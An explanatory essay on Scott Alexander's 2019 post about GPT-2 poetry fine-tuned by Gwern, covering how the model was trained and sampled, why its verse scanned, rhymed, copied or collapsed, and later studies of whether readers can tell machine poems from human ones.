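# Scott Alexander's "Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry" and the early debates over GPT-2

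## The blog post and the experiment behind it

On 14 March 2019 the essayist Scott Alexander published *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry* on Slate Star Codex, his blog about psychiatry, science, politics and artificial intelligence. The short post presents a dozen passages of computer-generated verse with Alexander's comments between them, followed by 186 responses. The verse came from GPT-2, a language model (a program trained to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it) that OpenAI had announced a month earlier. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent researcher who publishes long technical essays on his own website, had further trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on old English poetry. *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* (Gwern and Presser, 2019) describes the work in full, including the commands.

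Alexander begins by admitting a mistake. He had tried the ordinary GPT-2 on verse, got neither rhyme nor metre, and concluded that the limit was fundamental, reasoning that a system that had never heard sound "can't derive these complex rhythms just from meaningless strings of letters." Gwern's version managed the rhythm and, for a few lines at a time, the rhyme, so Alexander now attributes the earlier failure to a lack of training data.

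### How GPT-2 produces text

Given a stretch of text, GPT-2 assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is the unit the model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper in which OpenAI described the model, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words tend to have a token to themselves, rarer ones break up into pieces, and single bytes serve as a fallback, so the scheme can encode any string at all. No token carries a record of how it sounds. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before it:

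p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

To generate text, a program runs this prediction in a loop. Suppose the text so far is "The curfew tolls the knell of parting". The model returns 50,257 probabilities, with "day" presumably near the top. The program picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. It never goes back to change an earlier token. GPT-2 can take in at most 1,024 tokens at a time, roughly sixty to a hundred lines of verse, and anything further back has no effect on the next choice.

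Training uses the same prediction, but on text that people wrote. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to make that token slightly more probable. The loss measures the model's error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next token, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in twelve for the right token, and a loss of 1.95 to about one in seven.

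Radford and colleagues collected text from web pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users. This came to about 8 million documents, or 40 GB. They trained models of four sizes, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

OpenAI released these in stages, in February, May, August and November 2019, smallest first. It said it held back the larger ones for fear of malicious use, such as deceptive or abusive text produced in bulk. Gwern and Presser report that by November OpenAI had seen no particular misuse beyond a few anecdotes about content mills. Only the 117-million-parameter model was public when Alexander wrote his post, and all the machine verse in the post comes from it.

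### Training on verse

Even without further training, GPT-2 would often continue a poem when given the opening, but it easily lapsed into prose, especially after a single line. Gwern and Presser suggest two reasons. One line is weak evidence that the text is a poem, and prose is so much more common on the web that it is the likelier continuation. Verse must also have been a tiny share of the original training text, since Reddit users seldom link to it. Alexander's diagnosis is therefore a little loose, because the model lacked verse rather than data in general. The ordinary model was trained on 40 GB of text, and Gwern's poetry came to 117 MB, about 0.3% of that.

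Gwern's remedy was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a narrower body of text, or corpus. He chose *A Gutenberg Poetry Corpus*, which the poet and programmer Allison Parrish had assembled from hundreds of books on Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright works. The corpus has 3,085,117 lines, about 22 million words, nearly all from before 1923.

The corpus had flaws, some of which show in the output. It stores each line separately with a number for its source book, but omits authors, titles and the breaks between poems. Prefaces, footnotes and scraps of Latin are mixed in with the verse. Popular poems are repeated, with Thomas Gray's *Elegy Written in a Country Churchyard* appearing eight times and Percy Bysshe Shelley's "To a Skylark" about twelve. Gwern learned afterwards that a filter for offensive language had also removed harmless words such as "Pakistan"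 and "homogenous". He judged the corpus unfit for serious academic work but fine for playing around with.

OpenAI had published no code for fine-tuning and declined requests for it, so Gwern used a program by a developer known as nshepperd. He ran it on an Nvidia 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card whose 11 GB of memory was only enough to process two extracts per training step. After an hour or two, with the loss around 3.6, the model was already generating recognisable verse.

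The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, caused trouble. At the default of 0.001, the loss fell to about 2.5 overnight and stuck there. Gwern stopped the run, edited the code by hand to cut the rate to a tenth of the default, and resumed. Later he cut it again, far more sharply, and the loss fell to about 1.95. He suspected that the tiny batches were the cause, since two extracts give only a noisy estimate of which way to move the parameters, and large steps based on a noisy estimate overshoot.

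The full run took 519,407 steps and 72 hours of computing, but nearly all of the learning happened in the first 16 hours. Gwern took so little improvement after that as a sign that the model was too small for the corpus and that a bigger one would do better.

### Two versions, and what the book numbers did

For this first run Gwern had stripped out the book numbers. He then trained the resulting model further on the same corpus with the numbers restored, so that every line began with its book's number and a vertical bar, as in "1645|When first he won the fairy clime." This took another 224,474 steps and 31 hours, and the loss settled at about 1.6. That figure makes the numbered version look better than it is, because the repeated book numbers are very easy to predict.

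In the plain corpus, nothing marks where one book ends and the next begins, so the model can infer the change only from the words. A number on every line shows which book the text comes from. Gwern would have liked to include authors and titles, but the corpus identified text only by book. The model still learned to use the numbers. Two unprompted samples whose lines carry the number 24869 both imitate the *Ramayana*, the Sanskrit epic of Ráma's war with Rávaṇ, though the program generated them independently.

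In a comment under the Slate Star Codex post, Gwern set out four options: the plain version with or without a prompt (a text to continue), and the numbered version with or without a prompt. The numbered version's prompt usually includes a number. Without a prompt, the numbered version generates its own number and verse that fits it.

This last habit let Gwern steer the style without looking anything up. He fed in a poem without numbers several times and checked which number the model put in front of its continuations. If the samples agreed, he placed that number before the poem's lines and ran the model again. For a passage from Alexander Pope's *Essay on Criticism*, three samples pointed to numbers beginning with 385, and he chose 38511. For Shelley's "Ozymandias", the model tended to produce numbers starting with 88, and he used 8820. Allen Ginsberg's "Howl", from 1956, resembled little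 in the corpus. Gwern struggled to find a number for it, and the continuations largely lacked its vocabulary and style. When he tried single famous lines, the samples mostly didn't agree on a number, probably because the lines were too short.

The model had learned to associate numbers with styles of writing, but it could match a prompt to the wrong style, so the numbers can't be read as catalogue entries. When Gwern searched the corpus for Pope's name, he found a book numbered 32190, not 38511. Famous lines from *Hamlet* and *Romeo and Juliet* both tended to bring up 1006, which Gwern took as a hint that Shakespeare was memorable enough for the model to recognise. Yet the continuations under that number mention Beatrice, Purgatory and Dante, and they read like a Victorian translation of the *Divine Comedy*.

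### How the published poems were chosen

Gwern generated 1,000 samples from each version with no prompt. The program chose each token from the 40 most likely, at a temperature of 0.9 (temperature controls how random each choice is). A file of 1,000 samples in his *‘GPT poetry’ directory* is dated 6 March 2019, eight days before Alexander's post. He also prompted the numbered version, which he thought was better, with eleven well-known poems and single lines, taking three continuations for each.

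Gwern then looked through the first 100 unprompted samples from the numbered version and put roughly the best ten on his page. Alexander chose separately from the whole stock. Seven of his twelve machine-generated passages come from unprompted samples. Three come from prompts: two imitations of Pope, and a stanza beginning "My heart, why come you here alone?", which the model generated after the first line of Tennyson's "Ulysses". The other two, an imitation of Homer and one of Gray's *Elegy*, come from the training log.

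Most of these are excerpts. The eleven Homeric lines that open Alexander's selection come from the middle of a sample of some sixty lines, and he cuts them off in mid-sentence. The passage he calls *Elegy* fan fiction comes directly after twelve lines that the model reproduced from Gray almost word for word. The lines after Gray's include words that do not occur in the *Elegy*, such as "mirage", "seraph" and "Platonic", and Gwern could not find some of the phrases anywhere in the corpus. Gwern and Presser identify a longer case of copying among the unprompted samples, where 87 consecutive lines are Shelley's "To a Skylark".

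Alexander printed some failures, including both Pope passages, which collapse within a few lines. But his readers still saw a small and favourable part of more than two thousand samples.

### The larger models

Gwern tested his guess about size after OpenAI released the 345-million-parameter model in May 2019. At first it would not fit on his graphics card, even with one extract per step. nshepperd solved this by adding gradient checkpointing, a technique that discards intermediate results during training and recomputes them when needed, which saves memory but slows training. After about a week of training, the loss was 1.915, against roughly 2 for the small model. Gwern had expected a bigger drop, but he found the samples noticeably more coherent and singled out the imitations of Dante and of classical epic as remarkably good.

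In October the programmer Shawn Presser worked on the corpus instead. He used gaps in the line numbering to guess where poems and stanzas began, and inserted the missing breaks. Gwern retrained the smallest model on the cleaned text, reached a loss of about 1.73, and rated the poems competitive with those of the model three times its size. Cleaning the data therefore seems to have helped about as much as the extra parameters had. The two then added some 20 MB of mostly modern verse from the Poetry Foundation's website, and the smallest model reached a final loss of 1.61 on the combined corpus.

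The 1.5-billion-parameter model, released in November, was too big to train properly on Gwern's graphics card. Gwern and Presser moved to Google's TPUs, chips built for neural networks, and by mid-December they were training a single model on about a hundred of them. Gwern considered the resulting poems substantially better. He thought they were perhaps better even when the large model's loss was still 2.6, though the smallest model had reached 1.6 on the same corpus. He reasoned that a model can lower its loss by getting spelling and small words right, whereas readers notice whether a poem holds together over many lines, which the large model handled better from the start.

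The loss eventually fell to 1 and below, but the samples got worse, apparently because the model had begun to overfit the corpus, so the pair settled for a saved copy from step 500,522. Gwern was wary of crediting the improvement to size alone. The large model had been trained with far more computation, and he suspected that the smallest one could also have reached a loss below 1.6 with a similar amount.

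## How the model handled metre and rhyme, and why its poems fell apart

### Metre

Alexander's selection opens with eleven lines in the manner of Homer, about Hector and the burning of ships, which he calls perfect iambic pentameter. That is a line of ten syllables in which, by the basic pattern, every second syllable carries a stress, as in "In SAC-ri-FICE; with TOR-ches AND with BELLS". A reader posting on Slate Star Codex as JASSCC objected to the third line, "And Phrygian warriors. So, we will dispatch". With every vowel sounded it has twelve syllables: and Phry-gi-an war-ri-ors so we will dis-patch. Another reader, MilfordTrunion, replied that in both long words the "i" can run into the vowel after it, which leaves ten:

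and PHRY-gian WAR-riors. SO, we WILL dis-PATCH

JASSCC accepted this but thought two such compressions in one line were a little tortured. James Reed answered that both are standard elisions, under rules that go back to Greek and Latin verse. Reed's argument is stronger, because poets in this style elided constantly, and a later line of the passage has ten syllables only if "power" counts as one. With these elisions, all eleven lines scan, even the one containing the name "Menoetiades".

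Readers had the same argument about the start of a Pope imitation, "Pride even in numbers; wit's a kind pretence". A reader called phoenixy counted eleven syllables. Others pointed out that old verse often shortens "even" to "e'en", just as hymn singers give "heaven" one syllable however the book spells it.

Keeping the beat is only part of a poet's skill with metre. A reader called megavolt thought GPT-2 could manage a line but not really a stanza, and compared the samples with Tennyson's "Free hearts, free foreheads – you and I are old", where a long pause and two stresses side by side mark the turn of the poem. Reed disputed the technical description but agreed about the craftsmanship.

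### Rhyme, and whether the model was copying

Alexander thought the model could rhyme well enough but had trouble keeping up "the will to rhyme". Its imitation of Gray's *Elegy* shows this. The first new stanza rhymes "dreams" with "seems" and "lies" with "skies", but the line "Majestic yet majestic, and of seems" is ungrammatical, and "seems" is probably there because the line needed a rhyme. The next stanza rhymes "dreams" with itself and "cell" with "shell". Later, in the part Alexander left out, one stanza has a single rhyme, "dim" with "hymn", and after that there are long runs of lines with none.

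He guessed that much of the corpus was blank verse, which has metre but no rhyme. If so, an unrhymed line was always a plausible continuation, and each missed rhyme made the text so far look more like blank verse.

Good rhymes can also be a sign of copying. Gwern and Presser found the rhyming in the Gray sample suspiciously good, which led them to the twelve lines taken from the *Elegy* itself. They had noticed no copying on that scale from the version without book numbers, and suspected that the numbers had helped the model to memorise. But copying was not limited to the version with numbers. One of the poems they picked out after cleaning the corpus begins "When I am dead, my dearest", and its first three lines are the opening of Christina Rossetti's "Song". It departs from her text in the fourth line.

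The most disputed phrase was "King of all the Blest", the *Ramayana* imitation's name for the god Indra. Alexander could not find the epithet anywhere else and assumed that the program had invented it. A reader called atticade believed that it existed in Sanskrit and suggested that GPT-2 had translated it. Gwern thought this very unlikely, because the original web text would have had to include the Sanskrit, and the model would have had to learn its meaning and retain it through days of training on verse that never uses the English phrase. Since "King of" is a stock formula and "blest" a stock word, Gwern thought the model had arrived at the phrase independently. That is the simplest explanation unless a close variant turns up in Ralph Griffith's Victorian translation, whose rhyming eight-syllable lines the sample resembles. The sample certainly stays close to some printed edition, since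 it puts a footnote number, "(924)", after the name of the demon Rávaṇ. Alexander's version leaves the number out.

### Learning sound from text

Some of the rhymes go beyond matching letters. One quatrain that Alexander admired rhymes "hung" with "tongue", and another passage rhymes "alone" with "grown", pairs whose spelling gives little sign that they rhyme. The quatrain's other rhyme, "wood" with "flood", works better on the page than aloud for a modern reader, but poets have long used it, so here too the model followed their practice.

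Gwern and Presser wondered whether the model had memorised particular rhyming pairs or was "inferring the latent phonetics" from the tokens that occur together. It could learn to rhyme two words even if the corpus never paired them. Suppose some poems rhyme "state" with "fate" and others rhyme "fate" with "gate". All three words then occur at the ends of neighbouring lines, and training tends to give words that share a position similar internal representations. The model can then rhyme "state" with "gate" even if no poem in the corpus does. Enough overlaps like this group words much as a rhyming dictionary does.

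The model can learn metre from line breaks. A line break is a token, so the model lowers its loss by predicting where lines end, which requires something like a running count of syllables. After "And Phrygian warriors. So, we will", eight of the line's ten syllables are used. A word stressed on its second syllable, such as "dispatch" or "destroy", fits the remaining space, but "carry", stressed on its first, does not. Old books also mark some elisions in their spelling. Gray's text has "glimm'ring" and "wand'ring" where the model's copy has "glimmering" and "wandering". From a corpus with both spellings of the same line, the model could learn that the longer form can take the place of the shorter.

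Researchers have since looked for this kind of knowledge inside newer models. None of them examined Gwern's model, so their results show what a network can learn from text alone, but only suggest by analogy what his model learned.

McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers. They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a word's embedding which of 44 English speech sounds the word contains. The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words. A probe can also exploit accidental patterns, so they trained another on random numbers, and it scored 42%.

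They then tested whether the model uses this information. They asked it for words that rhyme with a given word, and meanwhile changed that word's embedding E:

E′ = E + c(μ − ξ)

Here ξ is the probe's direction for the word's own vowel, μ is the direction for a different vowel, and c sets the strength of the change. As c grew, the answers tended to switch to words with the new vowel. McLaughlin and colleagues also traced how the sound reaches the answer. They took one prompt that leads to "keen" as a rhyme for "clean" and another that leads to "back" as a rhyme for "track", and swapped the outputs of single components between the two runs. Swapping the output of one attention head, a component that carries information from one position in the text to another, shifted the answer by 0.48 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. The next largest shift was 0.19. Llama's training data probably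 included dictionaries and pronunciation guides as well as poems, so it may have had an easier way to learn the sounds than Gwern's model had.

### When the rhyme is chosen

A model that has learned which words rhyme may still not choose one until it reaches the end of the line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the best-known evidence that a model can choose earlier, which comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers found an internal feature for "rabbit" that was active before the second line began and that shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. When they altered the feature, the model wrote a different line.

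*What's the plan?* (2026) describes a similar intervention on Gemma2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. After a first line ending in "brick", the model normally finished the couplet with "trick" or "stick". When the researchers changed its internal state at the line break, pushing it away from "-ick" rhymes and towards "-ore" rhymes, it produced lines ending in "core".

There is less evidence of planning in smaller models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gave 985 first lines to models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The 8-billion-parameter ones completed over 70% with at least a matching vowel, as in "craze" and "page", yet showed little sign of planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested whether probes could read the coming rhyme better from the line break than from later points in the line. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model showed a clear advantage for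 the line break, and those with up to 8 billion parameters did not. Even a clear advantage would show only that the information is present there. Changing the model's internal state at the line break and seeing the rhyme change would be stronger evidence.

The smallest model in those tests had 600 million parameters, about five times as many as the one behind Alexander's samples. Poetry made up a much larger share of the training data for Gwern's model, but it would still be surprising if the model planned its rhymes. Without a plan, it would near the end of a line partway through a sentence, with only a syllable or two left, and few rhyming words would fit. It would then have to break the grammar, as in "of seems", or abandon the rhyme.

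### Why the Pope imitations collapsed

Alexander reports that every imitation of Pope began with a good couplet and then degenerated. In one, the first couplet is flawless and ends with "A seraph trembles at the specious glove". The next couplet still rhymes, "state" with "fate", but its second line has fourteen syllables and contains the word "disdiscoveries". The metre soon breaks down, then the grammar, and the passage ends with "as well as well as well". Alexander had seen the same decline many times in ordinary GPT-2, and asked readers who understood the model better to explain it.

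A reader called vV_Vv gave the technical name for the problem, exposure bias. In training, the model only continues text written by people, but in use it must continue its own text, which differs slightly from anything it trained on. This makes its next prediction a little worse and the text a little stranger, and the errors build up. Another reader, theandreinfante, compared it to a self-driving car trained only on recordings of good drivers. Once the car drifts towards the edge of its lane, it faces a situation the recordings never covered, so it steers worse and drifts further until it leaves the road.

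Small risks add up quickly over the length of a poem. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of sending the text permanently astray. The share of texts still on track after n tokens is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 78% after 25 tokens, or roughly two lines of verse, and 37% after 100. With a risk of 0.1%, the share takes 1,000 tokens to fall to 37%, which fits theandreinfante's remark that samples from the full-sized GPT-2 lasted much longer before going astray.

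However, the assumption that the model cannot recover from an error is too strong. Under that assumption, only about one text in twenty would still be intact after some 300 tokens, yet the Homeric passage begins at about that point, 26 lines into its sample. It also contains a slip, "returns his safe return", after which the model continues in good metre for another thirty lines or so. Exposure bias explains why errors can compound, but not why they did so within a few lines of Pope when the Homer held up for sixty.

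Gwern blamed the corpus for the way the poems fell apart. The book he had found by searching for Pope's name opens with title pages, publishers' addresses and Latin epitaphs, and a model that had learned to associate Pope with such material might break into prose at any moment. One continuation of Shelley's "Ozymandias" offers some support, since it starts with what looks like a footnote about an Aztec king. But poems seldom name their author, so a search for "Alexander Pope" was bound to turn up prose, whatever else the corpus held. Such material also cannot explain the decline that Alexander saw in ordinary GPT-2, which had never trained on this corpus.

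The prompt may have contributed to the incoherence, because the number Gwern guessed for Pope, 38511, may not have belonged to any book in the corpus. In the raw output the number soon changes, to 3851166 in one sample and 38511861 in another. Two lines that Alexander describes as "just periods" are the full stops that followed corrupted book numbers, left behind when the digits were removed. But the number cannot be the whole cause, because Gwern also guessed the one for "Ozymandias" and those samples were more coherent.

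### How sampling lets errors in

The slips that start the decline need not be the model's own mistakes. The program that picks each token can introduce them too. The model gives every possible token i a score zᵢ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature (T) of 1, the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1, they have about 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at T = 2.

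Gwern used top-k sampling, which picks only from the k most likely tokens, in this case 40. A fixed k throws away good options where hundreds of words would do, and keeps 39 bad ones where only one token makes sense. If the sensible token has a probability of 99%, the program will pick one of the others about once in a hundred such choices, which is the risk assumed in the calculation above. Since many tokens are only pieces of words, and the program never goes back, a single bad pick can also force a nonsense word. That is probably how "dis" ended up in front of "discoveries".

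Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, say 90%, rather than a fixed number of tokens. In the example above, that set contains only the sensible token. Ari Holtzman and colleagues proposed the method in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* in April 2019, a month after Alexander's post. Gwern and Presser recommended it soon afterwards and used it for the largest model.

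A reader called summerstay suggested a remedy that needed no new method. When a nonsense line appears, a person goes back to the line before it and generates again. This removes each error before the model builds on it, so errors don't compound.

### Why loops are different

The "Emperor Wu" poem fails differently, by repeating itself. It repeats the line "The Emperor Wu (the great Wu), majestical" more than twenty times, though "rapacious" replaces "majestical" from about halfway through, except in one later line. There are no nonsense words and the grammar never breaks down. The model produces gibberish when it spreads probability over many poor options for the next token, whereas in a loop it gives nearly all the probability to one token, so the text hardly changes.

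Loops arise because repetition is a good prediction. Songs and ballads have refrains, and a text that has repeated a line five times will probably repeat it a sixth time. Researchers at Anthropic have since described components in language models, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a repeated phrase rises with each repetition, so a loop becomes harder to leave the longer it runs. In "Emperor Wu", "rapacious" probably first appeared by chance, and the same process then kept it recurring.

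Choosing a temperature therefore involves a trade-off between repetition and gibberish. Gwern and Presser found that 0.7, the usual setting for GPT-2 prose, caused too many repeated lines in verse, and that 0.9 to 1 worked much better. Raising it further would make unlikely tokens more probable and so increase the risk of gibberish. Nucleus sampling reduces this trade-off but does not remove it. One of the largest model's poems, sampled with p at 0.9, gets stuck on "Mosquito" and then on variations of "better than expected". Both failures can also occur in the same poem. A third Pope imitation, which Alexander did not print, loses its grammar within a few lines and then repeats "for lamb" over and over.

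### Would strict verse stay human?

A poet who works in strict forms and wrote the *Seven Secular Sermons* responded to the samples with the essay *On the significance of Gwern's poem generator*. The essay concedes free verse to machines but predicts that highly structured poetry will remain human "for now". The poet expects such poetry to be harder to automate than the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, though probably easier than a convincing novel. The essay argues that there is little verse in common metre to train on, and that the learning methods of the time were poor at satisfying many strict and independent rules at once. A program could discard every line that broke a rule, but the poet thought that so strict a filter would make it very hard for a model to learn.

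The first reason was doubtful even then, because one of Alexander's own samples is in common metre, which alternates lines of eight and six syllables and is used in many English hymns and ballads. The sample begins "And they have seen the last light fail". Its first two stanzas keep the syllable count exactly, and the metre loosens only in the third. The first stanza rhymes its second and fourth lines, and the second also rhymes its first and third.

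The second reason was stronger. Gwern made a similar point when a reader suggested regenerating any line that broke the rhyme scheme. Each added rule makes an acceptable line rarer and slower to find, and because the model wrote the earlier lines without regard to what the later ones would need, it may have no good way to continue. Brute force did work for rhyme alone. Gwern and Presser mention that Douglas Summers-Stay got GPT-2 to rhyme by generating continuations until one matched a rhyming dictionary.

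The recent tests set a much easier task than the one the poet had in mind, because a couplet needs only one rhyme, while a long poem in common metre has to keep up its rhymes, line lengths and beat for many stanzas. Even so, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 models failed to match the vowel in up to three couplets out of ten. Larger models are more dependable. The experiments in *Where's the Plan?* used 1,200 rhyming couplets on varied topics, all written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

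## How much of the meaning came from the reader

Robert Jones, a reader of the Slate Star Codex post, was impressed by the word "disdiscoveries", which probably began as a bad pick by the sampling program. He reasoned that if a discovery brings something hidden to light, a disdiscovery must hide something once known. Another reader, muskwalker, loved the way Emperor Wu declines from "majestical" to "rapacious", a change that probably began by chance. Alexander had foreseen that what people expect of a poem affects what they find in it, and he included a small test of this in the post.

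### The Tennyson placebo

The last passage Alexander quotes is nine lines from Tennyson's "Ulysses", beginning "There gloom the dark, broad seas". It looks like another sample until he reveals the source. He calls it a placebo, meant to show whether real poetry sounds fake to someone who thinks a machine wrote it. He admits that it would have sounded fake to him. Without knowing the source, he would have skimmed the lines and assumed several mistakes: "gloom" as a verb, a last line that looks ungrammatical, and mariners whose souls seem to oppose their own foreheads. He could explain the first two, but the foreheads still puzzled him.

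A careful reader can work out the grammar of the passage, and some of Alexander's readers did, though they disagreed about the image. A reader called g pointed out that the souls oppose the thunder and the sunshine with free hearts and free foreheads. C. Y. Hollander added that "opposed" means little more than "faced" here, and that the forehead probably stands for the mind as the heart stands for the feelings. Someone else thought the sailors might just not be wearing hats.

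Yoav6 fell for the trick, and had expected someone to cite the foreheads as proof that the AI understood nothing. Several others noticed Tennyson but still thought the model had produced the lines. Deiseach thought it was copying chunks of "Ulysses". Betty Cook noticed that the sense carried over from one line to the next better than it should, decided that the model must have trained on the poem, and only then suspected Alexander. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky got as far as "Old age hath yet his honour and his toil", found it too good, and thought of checking for memorisation, though he said he had probably read the poem before. It was reasonable to suspect memorisation, since the model had copied Gray and Shelley.

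This was a very weak experiment. Alexander used one passage from one of the most famous poems in English, and put it after a dozen machine-made ones. A reader called emiliobumachar asked whether he had picked it because it looked wrong. Kevin Carlson wished he had used something harder to recognise, such as a less familiar Shakespeare sonnet. The test also could show only that people mistake Tennyson for a machine, not that they would mistake a machine for Tennyson. A reader called Bugmaster missed this distinction and took the placebo as evidence that AI could already fool critics.

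### Faces in trees

HeelBearCub thought the explanations of the foreheads showed what was wrong with the whole exercise, and compared it to people finding a face in a tree, after which some begin to say that trees produce faces. HeelBearCub argued that working out a difficult line makes sense when a person wrote it, but not when the author is a program that reliably trails off into gibberish. Another reader, eric23, said that because GPT-2's text almost makes sense, readers think they have missed its meaning and try harder to find it, always in vain. eric23 called it "a written Rorschach test", after the inkblots that psychologists ask people to interpret.

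Ilforte, who had also skimmed the Tennyson and taken it for machine verse, suggested a way to tell the two apart. Reading the passage more slowly, Ilforte found a single thought in an irritatingly complicated arrangement, and could find nothing like that in the samples. The thought is easy to paraphrase: we have worked together and grown old, but we can still do something noble before we die. The samples do sometimes sustain an image, in one case for eight lines. The moon resembles a cup of blood-red wine, the next lines ask who will drink it, and four lines later every soul is crying "Drink!" But the passage makes no point with the image before moving on to paradise and the song of God.

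In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), Sarah Constantin described reading the prose samples that OpenAI published with GPT-2. They looked entirely normal when she skimmed them. When she concentrated, she found unicorns described as having one horn and, a sentence later, four, and a morning on which the mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. A few of her acquaintances could find nothing wrong even when they were looking for flaws. Her attention varied with her interest. A sample about Spanish history struck her as absurd, while one about video games, which bored her, seemed fine. She suspected that GPT-2 was already adequate for the "free-associational" side of poetry. She thought its continuations of "Howl" sounded like Ginsberg but did not imply the same beliefs about the world. Her evidence is introspective and anecdotal, and OpenAI had hand-picked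 the samples, but it fits what Ilforte and Alexander reported about themselves.

Constantin recommended a rule she called "default to null". Someone who doesn't understand a passage should act as if they had never read it, instead of assuming that it makes sense and the fault is theirs. The placebo shows a drawback, because a reader who followed this rule would discard Tennyson's reference to foreheads. People give difficult verse the benefit of the doubt because they often find meaning in it, and this is a bad habit only when much of what they read has no meaning behind it.

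Other readers replied that human poets rely on the same charity. One, citing T. S. Eliot's essay on Kipling, said that people don't expect a poem to make complete sense at first, which helps machine verse seem real. MostlyCredibleHulk had seen published modern poems that were no more coherent than the samples, including one very like "Emperor Wu". Incandenza answered that Gertrude Stein broke the rules in response to a tradition, whereas the AI was "just messing up". The distinction is fair, but it depends on knowing who wrote the text.

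A reader called cstmorr gave a similar reply to complaints about hand-picking, pointing out that people who make great art also produce a lot of rubbish, and that others decide what survives. But poets do much of the discarding themselves, while Gwern and Alexander had to do all of it for GPT-2.

### Can readers tell?

In a discussion of the Slate Star Codex post on the forum Hacker News, Gwern said that a fair contest would need random samples, rather than hand-picked ones like those he and Alexander had used, and judges who did not know where each poem came from. Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, ran similar experiments with GPT-2 and 830 participants. They gave the model the opening lines of human poems and paired the poems it produced with poems by people. In the first experiment, the human poets were novices and the researchers chose the best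 machine poems themselves. The second used poems by professionals and compared hand-picked machine poems with randomly drawn ones. Judges earned money for correct answers.

The judges could identify the random poems but not, reliably, the hand-picked ones. Selection makes this much difference because the person choosing needs only one success. If one sample in a hundred could pass for human work, a random sample has a 1% chance of passing, but someone who reads a hundred has a 63% chance of finding at least one that would (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Alexander had more than two thousand to choose from. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, describes a related result in which readers could not tell unaided machine haiku from human ones, but rated haiku that a machine and a person had produced together the most beautiful.

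ISRF's *AI Poetry and the Human Writing Subject* objects that few people read poetry closely, so most people's failure to spot a machine may be weak evidence about the verse. It also suggests that readers may be responding to the surprise of a computer writing poems rather than to the quality of the poems. Surprise may well have helped Alexander's samples, but it can't explain the results of a blind test, because the judges don't know which poems a computer wrote.

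By 2024, machine poems could pass as human without a person selecting the best ones. Porter and Machery took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and added the first five that ChatGPT 3.5 produced in each poet's style. Each of 1,634 people judged whether ten poems were by a human or a machine. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, because they took the machine poems for human work more often than the real ones. The five poems that people least often thought human were all by human poets. Porter and Machery think readers mistook the difficulty of real poems for a machine's incoherence, which is close to Alexander's guess about Tennyson. Most participants rarely read poetry, but those with more experience did no better unless they had seen the poems before.

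*Creating a digital poet* (2026) tested far fewer but better-prepared readers. Thirty-two humanities students and 18 graduates each judged three poems by established poets and three by a model under the pen name Naomi Efron. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the model's as human, and were right 51% of the time overall. With only 50 readers, the uncertainty range for that last figure is 45% to 57%, so they may have had a slight ability to tell the poems apart that the test was too small to detect.

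### Which do they prefer, and is it any good?

Readers who can't identify a machine poem may still like it more or less than a human one. Köbis and Mossink's participants slightly preferred the human poems, whether or not they knew which was which. Porter and Machery used a newer model and found that readers preferred the machine poems. In their second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on a seven-point scale. The machine poems scored higher on 13 of the 14 qualities measured, all except originality, and their overall quality was rated about one point higher. When the researchers said that a machine had written a poem, ratings fell by about 0.8.

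None of this shows whether the poems were good. Machine poems are easier to follow, and in Porter and Machery's experiment almost nine in ten of them rhymed throughout, compared with four in ten of the human poems. Someone who rarely reads poetry may reasonably enjoy such poems more than T. S. Eliot's. A test of quality needs readers who know poetry well.

The best such test used prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers with a Master of Fine Arts, the usual American degree in creative writing, to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, did the same from detailed instructions and examples. Then 28 readers with the same degree and 516 general readers compared pairs of excerpts without knowing their origin. The expert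 readers strongly preferred the human writing, choosing the machine text a little over a quarter of the time (odds ratios of 0.16 for closeness to the author's style and 0.13 for quality, where 1 would mean no preference). General readers had no clear preference on style and preferred the machine text on quality.

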